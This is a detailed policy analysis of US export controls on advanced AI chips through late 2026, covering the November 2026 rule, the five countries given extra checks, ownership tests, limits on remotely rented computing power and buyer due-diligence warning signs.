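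Meanwhile, the legal basis for non-enforcement was in doubt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that BIS had not given Congress the notice needed to put the policy into effect, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The November 2026 rule finally removed the worldwide license requirement and most of the other provisions. The provisions that remain include a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and computers, according to Morrison Foerster.

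### Deals with the Gulf states

The same week BIS abandoned the tiers, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Both countries belong to the D:4 group, so exporting advanced chips to them had required a license since November 2023. This gave Washington a lot of leverage, because the administration could offer approvals as part of a wider bargain.

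The UAE agreement centered on a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data center capacity. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE in turn promised to invest in data centers in the United States. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed AI company Humain announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

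These numbers were much larger than the country allocations, but the national approvals are a fairer comparison. G42's reported share would come to about 3.6 billion TPP a year if all the chips were B200s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 could have applied for up to 5.1 billion TPP in total by the end of 2027, so the deal would have given it roughly twice as much over three years.

Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42's authorization came after a six-month wait and covered about a third of the reported annual figure.

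Officials can tailor a deal to one buyer, which they can't do with a tier. G42, for example, once had close links to Chinese technology companies, and American officials pressed it for years to cut them before approving large sales. But the outcome also depends on what the buyer's government can offer. A rich country that invests in American data centers may get better terms than a poorer one that poses less risk, and neither can tell from the regulations how much it will be able to buy.

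### The American AI Exports Program

Trump set up the American AI Exports Program with an executive order of 23 July 2025. Its purpose is to sell complete packages of American technology, so that a foreign ministry or company doesn't assemble a system from several countries' products. The order asks groups of companies to propose packages that contain all of these parts:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
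- systems for collecting and labeling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models and the systems around them;
- applications for a particular purpose, such as health care, education or farming.

Applicants must also name their target countries, say who will own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help they want. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other agencies. Winning packages get priority for existing government support, including loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and help from American diplomats. The department began setting up the program in October 2025 by asking companies and the public how it should work.

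The program promotes exports to partners, but it doesn't exempt packages from export controls, because the order requires every proposal to comply with them. Since November 2026, if a group of companies sells a package to a Thai ministry that will own the servers, the chips need a license. If an American cloud company owns and runs the servers, the seller can probably avoid that requirement by reporting the sale, so the licensing rules favor that arrangement.

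### Five countries with extra checks

Instead of a worldwide system, the November 2026 rule adds five countries to those where advanced chips need a license: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. They "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

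BIS also warns in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. The new approach relies more on penalties than the AI Diffusion Rule did, which offered larger allocations to governments that cooperated.

Sales to American-owned companies in these countries are exempt only if the seller reports them, which Stan says must happen monthly. The security argument for treating American companies differently is that US authorities can investigate and punish them more easily. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. A Malaysian data center company and an American competitor may want the same servers, but only the Malaysian company has to wait for a license. Some local operators will presumably rent from American companies instead of buying chips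 themselves.

BIS's label fits some of the five countries better than others, and the case for including Brazil is the least clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains the choice, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data center project at the port of Pecém linked to TikTok and its Chinese founder, ByteDance. If so, BIS may be more worried about who will use the computing power than about smugglers.

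Sales billed to Singapore made up 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 statistics in Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the chips go straight to their final destinations without entering Singapore, so its large share of Nvidia's sales is weak evidence that chips are being diverted from there. For the same reason, a license requirement for shipments to Singapore will not cover many of the chips bought through Singapore, unless they are going to another listed destination.

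### How the governments responded

Singapore's government defended the country's status as a "trusted international business hub", Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would act against companies that use Singapore to get around them and could help American officials with checks. It had helped in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at the data center company Megaspeed. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS filed the rule for publication, the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

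Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government accepted that the country's data centers would have to comply, and planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

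Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but would not let the United States stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said the American condition was that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The five-country requirement instead concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks, or he may have conflated the two.

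Five days later, Anwar asked two ministers to find out from chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He had raised the matter with Wong and hoped to discuss it with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position.

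Brazil's government responded first by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the requirement could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centers it has been encouraging through a program called Redata. Queiroz stresses that the requirement is not an embargo, because Washington can still approve each sale.

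### Sorting buyers by who owns them

Country rules alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary almost anywhere. The ultimate-parent test, in force since November 2023, is meant to stop such evasion. It applies even if the parent is not on a blacklist and has done nothing wrong.

For the most powerful chips, BIS used the AI Diffusion Rule to move this test from the section of the EAR on end users to the new worldwide license requirement. Because of that move, exporters had to work out whether the test still applied after the May 2025 announcement.

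The problem became urgent when an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026. The memo alleged that Chinese companies could now get the best American chips without restriction through subsidiaries abroad. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The agency said that the license requirement had stayed in force because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

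Bloomberg then reported that officials disagreed about whether the government had accidentally left a gap, and whether sellers had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays the report, says the gap lasted nearly 18 months. But less than 13 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

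BIS has the better legal argument, because the text of the EAR required a license for these sales the whole time and the agency had only promised not to enforce what was new. But if sellers believed they needed no license and nobody corrected them for a year, they could have shipped chips as freely as if the requirement had lapsed. The number of chips shipped this way is not public.

The guidance also let "bona fide" data center operators keep using chips they already had until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering operators that may have received chips without the required license. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define "bona fide". The guidance gave sellers no similar relief and referred them to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

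A separate ownership rule deals with blacklisted companies. The Entity List used to apply only to the companies it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a business owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another.

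This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce between Trump and President Xi Jinping. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension", so a seller has to check whether BIS extended it before treating the rule as still suspended.

The two ownership tests overlap. The ultimate-parent test covers every Chinese-owned company, but only for advanced computing items. The affiliates rule also applies to other items, but covers only companies that listed parties own.

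### One order under changing rules

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 1,000 B200s, with a combined TPP of about 36 million. Its owner is a Shanghai software company that is not on any US list. The table compares it with two other companies in Malaysia that place the same order, one with a Malaysian owner and the other with an American owner.

| Date and rules | Chinese owner | Malaysian owner | American owner |
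|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule | License needed | No license | No license |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written, from 15 May 2025 | License needed, almost certain refusal | License or national approval needed | License or universal approval needed |
| Mid-2025, under BIS's later account of what it was enforcing | License needed | No license | No license |
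| December 2026 | License needed | License needed | No license if the seller reports the sale |

The Chinese-owned company needed a license at every date, but this was clearer to the seller at some dates than at others. In January 2025 there was a plain rule about the buyer's owner. By the middle of that year, a seller had to combine a regulation with an announcement about not enforcing it, and could easily reach the wrong answer. In December 2026 the order needs a license for two separate reasons, the destination and the owner. If the subsidiary would use the chips to provide computing power to its parent in Shanghai, the new control on remote access is a third reason.

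That overlap is useful when a buyer lies. If the company hides its Chinese owner, the seller still has to apply for a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, and officials can then look into the ownership. Before November 2026, the seller could have believed the lie and never applied.

The rules for the Malaysian-owned company have changed the most. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, its order would have used about 5 percent of the country's allocation unless the company had national approval. It then needed no license for a year and a half, but it needs one now.

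The chips would need a license whether or not the Shanghai parent were on the Entity List. If it were listed, the affiliates rule could also require a license for other American goods the subsidiary buys, including ordinary office equipment.

### Do wider sales cost more to police?

The AI Diffusion Rule rested partly on the idea that every additional sale abroad creates more to monitor. Malaysia offers some support for this. It has 117 data center projects, each a potential place to check. Its customs and enforcement agencies are helping to review past chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Malaysia has also asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers to help it enforce the restrictions, according to a Straits Times headline. The Malaysian government evidently doesn't know where all the chips are, so sales there have created work for both countries.

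The amount of enforcement work seems to depend more on how many companies handle the chips, and how well the authorities know them, than on how many chips a country buys. If 100,000 chips go to one campus in Abu Dhabi, inspectors have one site to visit and one operator to deal with. If the same number go to 100 companies with 1,000 chips each, there are 100 sites to visit and 100 sets of owners to investigate, and any of those companies might resell its chips. Japan and Germany can buy large numbers of chips without being on the November list.

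Evidence from the five countries can't settle the question, because BIS chose them for their diversion risk. Southeast Asia has long-established trade and investment links with China, and might have posed a diversion risk even if sales there had been modest.

Under strict rules, BIS and often three other departments must spend time on each license application, including the many from buyers that pose no risk. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created this work for most of the world, although pre-approval would have spared the largest operators repeated applications. The November 2026 rule limits this work to fewer countries and has American companies file reports instead. That saves money only if BIS staff read the reports and check them against what is in the data centers.

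## Controlling computing power that is rented abroad

A company can use an AI chip without owning it. A developer in Shanghai, for example, can send its code and data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. For most of the history of the chip controls, this was legal even when the developer could not have bought the same chips. The November 2026 rule restricts it by adding § 744.24 to the EAR.

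### Why renting was not an export

The old position dates from a January 2009 BIS letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing. The EAR apply to shipping or transmitting an item. BIS (2009) reasoned that a company selling computing capacity does not send its customer any goods, software or technology, so the service falls outside the regulations. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

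Sending controlled software or non-public technical manuals to a customer still counted as an export. An American provider also needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Renting out chips to train a general-purpose AI model would rarely meet that standard.

The 2009 letter also dealt with an earlier attempt to control remote use. Under one license exception, exporters could ship computers abroad only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. The company objected that a cloud service moves work between machines automatically, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical for such services and did not apply it to them. Section 744.24 mostly avoids this problem because it is based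 on the total computing power a data center provides, so officials don't have to work out which machine each user is on.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets results back, but the software stays there.

Letting customers rent computing power without an export license made sense when they mostly used the cloud to store files or run ordinary programs, but it fitted badly with the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. From November 2023, a seller needed a license to ship a single H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, yet the subsidiary could rent ten thousand of them from a nearby data center without a license.

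### How much Chinese companies rented

Chinese companies had remote access to foreign computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a summary by the Russian technology site ServerNews of a South China Morning Post report. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 2.8 million. Rental contracts are private, so any estimate is rough, and this one was published in October, before the new rule.

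If the estimate is even roughly right, renting mattered more than direct sales. The H200s and AMD chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 had about the same total computing power, equivalent to 976,000 H100s, but very few had arrived.

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, has about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Tencent is due to use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. ByteDance already had access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at an Nscale data center in Norway, according to a September report, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

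In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its AI on a GB300 cluster in Thailand. BIS began checking such rentals soon afterwards, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. People in the data center business told the site's reporters that many Chinese AI companies had chosen to train their models abroad and run them at home, because running a model needs less powerful hardware than training one.

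Some Chinese companies anticipated the rule. Reuters reported on 12 November, citing three unnamed people, that companies were contacting foreign data centers to reserve capacity before Washington acted. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) adds that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, and that smaller AI labs were considering Southeast Asia.

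### What section 744.24 requires

The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer chips in-country if the data center housing them will provide a lot of computing power to certain customers. It does not classify renting as an export, so the 2009 and 2014 opinions still stand in part. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the change as materially narrowing BIS's old position, not completely reversing it.

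These customers are companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The data center can be anywhere. BIS's rule refers to "data centers, wherever located", and it is meant to cover cases such as a data center in Norway that serves ByteDance. Some press accounts got this wrong. For example, the summary line of Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the data centers "in arms-embargoed nations".

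The control covers the chips in 3A090 and the computers in 4A090, along with related software and technology. It also covers products that contain these chips but have other classification numbers, for instance because of their encryption functions. Morrison Foerster notes that the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c is an exception. Nvidia's H20 is just below the thresholds for 3A090, so a data center full of H20s would apparently not need a license under this section.

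A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the use is happening or will happen, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking who a data center's customers are. But if a buyer lies convincingly, the seller may not have broken this part of the rule.

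The requirement applies above 12 million TPP. Exporters have to add up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. An operator that provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s at each of two sites is over the threshold if the sites are linked, but under it if their networks are separate. Large cloud companies routinely link many of their sites, so they may have to count most of a region as one data center.

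It is less clear whether several Chinese customers count together toward the threshold. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", which could mean their combined computing power. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold only if they are counted together.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. Suppose a company in Thailand bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and now wants to lease 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. The new use counts as an in-country transfer even though the Thai company isn't selling or moving any chips, so it needs a license before it starts the service. An operator that bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export needs a license for such a lease too.

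Using servers built by a foreign manufacturer does not avoid the license requirement either. The de minimis rule does not apply once anyone in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use, so the controlled American chip still needs a license, however small a part of the server it is.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep using rented chips to choose TikTok videos, but not to train its language models above the threshold. The company whose questions BIS answered in 2009 had said that a cloud provider can't see what programs its customers run. If so, an operator relying on this exemption has to take the customer's word for how the chips are used, since the same chips can do both jobs.

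Under the rule, BIS reviews license applications for rentals case by case and can approve as many as it likes. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese company faces if it tries to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, so renting may remain the easier route. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, nevertheless welcomed the rule, saying that the best American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

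### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, equals about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. It takes fewer newer chips to reach it. By Nvidia's published specifications, each GB200 chip has a TPP of about 40,000, slightly more than a B200 sold separately, so about 300 of them meet the threshold. Nvidia sells GB200s in racks of 72, which makes that about four racks.

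| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | about 2.9 million | about 4 |

The known deals are far above this threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Tencent's 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would be at least 20 times the threshold, because a GB300 is at least as powerful as a GB200.

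A cluster of 760 H100s can still do a lot. For training, developers often use 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the cluster's output is:

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

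The table compares this with the training of three models. The DeepSeek figure is calculated from the size of the model and its training data, Meta published its own figure, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the one for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Operations used in training | Time needed on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 4 years |
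| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | over 50 years |

The companies behind the leading models of 2026 mostly don't publish such figures, but they have probably used more than xAI did for Grok 4. Nobody could train a model like that on a single cluster below the threshold. But a developer could train something like DeepSeek V3, which was good enough to alarm officials in Washington when it came out. A cluster below the threshold could also handle smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a particular task.

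A limit higher than 12 million TPP would be much easier to evade by splitting computing power among data centers. A company would need more than 130 unlinked data centers, each below the current limit, to assemble the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only 14 if the limit were ten times higher. The current limit may still look strict for a rule aimed at frontier AI, since it is less than half a percent of the computing power needed to train Grok 4 in 90 days.

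BIS wrote the threshold as a fixed number, and chips keep getting faster. Based on Nvidia's figures for training, one rack of its newer Rubin chips has a TPP of about 10 million. A limit that allows four racks of GB200s will soon allow only one rack of the latest hardware. If BIS doesn't raise the threshold, the rule will apply to smaller and smaller customers, and license applications will increase.

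### Ways around the threshold

The most obvious way around the rule is to rent from several companies. A developer that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators has 7,000, and none of the operators needs a license. This would be a poor way to train one very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between data centers are much slower than those inside them. But a lot of AI work is easy to divide, including running small experiments, generating synthetic training data and answering users' questions.

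None of the ten operators would notice anything odd. Somebody could detect the pattern only by comparing customer names and payments across all of them, or by spotting heavy data traffic between the sites. If the customer had connected the sites itself, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centers.

A customer can also hide who owns it, and a contract or financial filing may reveal little about who uses the chips. ByteDance rented chips in Norway through a Singapore company called Spring, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The documents Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, according to Morales. Nothing suggests that this was illegal, and a search of company records would connect Spring to its parent.

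It would be harder to detect a reseller with no Chinese owners that rents the chips and quietly passes on access to them. The rule covers "indirect" access, so the arrangement would still require a license. Investigators could check where the money comes from, who guarantees the contract, whether the reseller has other customers and where users log in from. Log-in addresses are the weakest evidence because they are easy to disguise.

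Chinese companies can also use finished models through an online interface without renting any chips. A customer that sends enough requests to keep 760 H100s busy uses as much computing power as one that rents 760 H100s. It is uncertain whether using a model this way counts as "indirect access". Ordinary use of a chatbot presumably doesn't, but a contract that reserves several racks to run one model for one Chinese company looks much more like a rental. The model provider could tell the two apart from its billing records, which show how much text each customer has processed and whether it pays for reserved machines.

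Chinese internet companies could easily claim the exemption for recommender systems falsely, since many of them do run such systems. The chips' power use and network traffic might reveal a false claim. Recommending videos takes more power when more people are watching, so the load rises and falls through the day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips close to full power for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. An operator can measure power and traffic without reading the customer's data, but the measurements are not conclusive, because companies also have to train their recommender systems.

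Data centers in the United States seem to fall outside the rule. BIS describes it as covering "overseas data centers", and neither selling chips to an American data center nor the data center's later use of them is an export. Under § 744.24, a Chinese company would therefore find it easier to rent computing power in Virginia than in Norway, although other laws may apply to such customers.

### Services that were already running

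BIS requires data centers that were already providing this much computing power before 19 November to get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

That penalty is unusual, because BIS normally threatens fines or prosecution. It may have had trouble doing so here. If a data center keeps serving the same customer with the same chips, it is hard to identify any export, re-export or transfer that happened after the rule took effect. The unusual penalty could still work well, because a company that rents out AI chips has to keep buying new ones to stay in business.

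In the rule, BIS also takes a position on whether earlier services of this kind were legal, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The operators have a strong case that these services were legal, because two official letters state that computing services are outside the EAR and BIS let companies rely on those letters for years. As recently as May 2026, the agency told bona fide data center operators that they could keep using their chips for now (BIS 2026).

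The government does have some arguments. The two letters answered questions about specific facts, and in the first BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS also describes the existing control as a license requirement for chips exported "for" companies with a Chinese parent. If an operator bought 6,000 chips under a contract to lease all of them to one Chinese company, officials could argue the chips were for that company from the start. That argument would be much less convincing for a data center with hundreds of customers.

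According to 华尔街见闻, Chinese companies could already get into legal trouble if they rented controlled computing power without permission while on the Entity List, or if they used shell companies and false documents to get it.

The dispute matters most to companies that have already invested. Nscale must now find out whether its Norwegian service to ByteDance can continue. The company is British, so it can't use the exemption for American companies. The Tencent deal in Indonesia has a further problem, because Indonesia is one of the five countries where chip shipments now need a license anyway.

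### What the industry objects to

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments, so most of the formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the main issues to be the size of the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. It advises operators with several sites to consider, among other things, whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so would make some operators less efficient and might not reduce the computing power their Chinese customers get.

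Operators also object to the amount of checking. BIS expects chip sellers and data centers to check who directly and indirectly owns their customers, a big change for a business that was told in 2009 that it didn't have to ask about nationality. The comment period also closes only four weeks before the 90-day deadline, so existing operators will probably have to apply for licenses or drop customers before BIS responds to any comments.

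Within a week, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell and data centers in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The head of Liquid Compute, a company in the rental market, said that operators were "trying to broker it into the US". This is a loss for the operators, but it is also what officials wanted. The falling prices suggest that Chinese customers had made up much of the demand and that operators expected the rule to keep out at least some of them.

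### An unusual author

BIS acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This does not affect the rule's legal force, because BIS issued it and it is now part of BIS's regulations. But BIS has to interpret a text that other officials wrote, and exporters have to ask BIS when they have questions about linked data centers or "indirect" access.

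Neither department has explained the arrangement, so the possible reasons are guesses. The White House may not have trusted BIS to write a strict rule, because BIS was being criticized at the time for approving H200 sales to China. Another possible reason is that the Treasury Secretary has been leading trade talks with Beijing, and a control with case-by-case review gives Washington something to bargain with.

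In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it was probably not the reason for the rule. Lawyers and journalists had already been waiting for it, and four days before its release The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the work was nearly done.

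BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. BIS did not take public comments in advance, which is fairly routine for export controls because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the normal requirement to consult the public first. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) describes skipping advance comments as a shortcut that agencies usually keep for urgent cases. The act also rules out the most common kind of lawsuit against federal regulations, so an operator challenging § 744.24 in court would have to argue that it violates the Constitution or goes beyond the powers Congress gave.

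### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question of BIS's powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to treat remote access to controlled chips like a physical export. BIS would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of use before acting. It might also be able to control the computing power that foreign customers rent inside the United States.

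The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, and it was still pending in the Senate in August. In November, the Chinese companies rushing to reserve capacity were worried that the Nvidia scandal would make the bill more likely to pass, as Bot Mutiny noted. The new rule could make it less likely to pass if senators decide that the problem has been dealt with. If the Senate hasn't passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

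## Checking who the customer is

BIS can't look into every buyer of AI chips, so it leaves much of the checking to the companies that make and sell them. These companies usually know more about a buyer than officials do, but they make money from the sale.

### What counts as knowing

Some requirements apply regardless of what the seller knew. If a seller ships a server to a firm on the Entity List without a license, BIS can bring a civil case even if the seller did not know who the buyer was. Other requirements, including the November 2026 control on rented computing power, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

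Under the export rules, a company counts as knowing a fact about a customer if it is aware that the fact is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the company disregarded information it already had. BIS also forbids "self-blinding", its term for deliberately not finding out.

No regulation defines "high probability" as a percentage. US foreign bribery law uses the same standard, and Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* argues that the standard lets companies concentrate on their riskiest customers instead of investigating every customer as thoroughly as possible. BIS stressed the standard in its July 2024 guidance and applied it the next month in a settlement with a US company.

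BIS can also publish what it knows, which makes it hard for companies to plead ignorance afterward. In May 2025 it warned that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, had probably been made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this warning as passing the agency's own knowledge on to industry.

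Under BIS's general guidance, a seller can normally rely on what a customer says unless there is a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag. If there is one, the seller has to investigate the use, the user and the destination until it has a satisfactory explanation. If it can't find one, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS apparently expects sellers to check a customer's owners even when there is no red flag.

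### Eleven warning signs

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs to look for in buyers of advanced chips. The agency says little about why they matter, but most of the reasons are easy to work out.

| Warning sign | Why it is informative |
|---|---|
| The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | The controls began that month, so a new buyer may be acting for a company they cut off |
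| The customer's purchases rose sharply after October 2022 | An established company may have started buying for others |
| The customer gives a home address and no other site, for more chips than one person could use | A home can't power or cool many servers |
| The company has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from another version | A real data center company has to attract customers, and one version may name owners that the other leaves out |
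| The installation address or the location of the parent company is unknown | The seller needs both to work out whether it needs a license |
| The recipient is a freight forwarder, bank, mail center or similar business | Somebody else is probably the real user |
| The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list | A listed company may be trading under a new name |
| The user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Nobody could run the servers there |
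| The purchaser's address is in a country where the chips need a license | The purchaser may plan to move them there from a less restricted delivery address |
| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | The chips may be going somewhere else |
| A company that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | A Chinese company may be the real customer |

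The two signs based on October 2022 are now weak. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide, so a large share of honest buyers also started or expanded after that date. The signs still justify checking a company's history, but they give little reason to turn it away.

Power and cooling are probably the best evidence on BIS's list because they are expensive to fake. Smugglers can read the list too, and anyone can put up a convincing website in an afternoon.

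BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced servers, but that cutoff is now too high to rely on. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 13 with cooling, so 10 megawatts can run about 6,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule can require a license for roughly 760 H100s serving Chinese companies, and that many chips need only about 1.2 megawatts.

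### An order for 2,000 servers

Suppose a company registered in Singapore eight months ago orders 2,000 servers, each with eight B200s, for a data center there. At around $400,000 a server, the order is worth about $800 million. Unless the buyer has an American parent, the seller needs a license, because Singapore is now one of the five countries with extra checks. The seller still has to investigate the buyer, because it must describe the buyer and the intended use in its application.

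The seller starts by checking names against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties. The seller should search for the buyer, its directors and owners, the data center and the shipping company, including any names in Chinese characters. An eight-month-old company will almost certainly pass, since officials have had little time to list it. Checking the address may reveal more, for example that a listed company rents the same office.

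The seller then checks who owns the customer. If Singapore's company register lists only one shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands whose owners are not public, the seller asks for certified documents showing every owner up to the top of the chain. If the top company has its headquarters in Shenzhen, BIS will almost certainly refuse a license. If the chain ends with a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, the ultimate-parent test may not apply, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on anyone's nationality. The seller should still ask where that person got $800 million. A loan guarantee from a Chinese internet company would be a much better clue to who the real customer is than the share register.

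BIS has extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). If the suspension ends then, the rule could apply to servers delivered after that date, even if the contract was signed in December.

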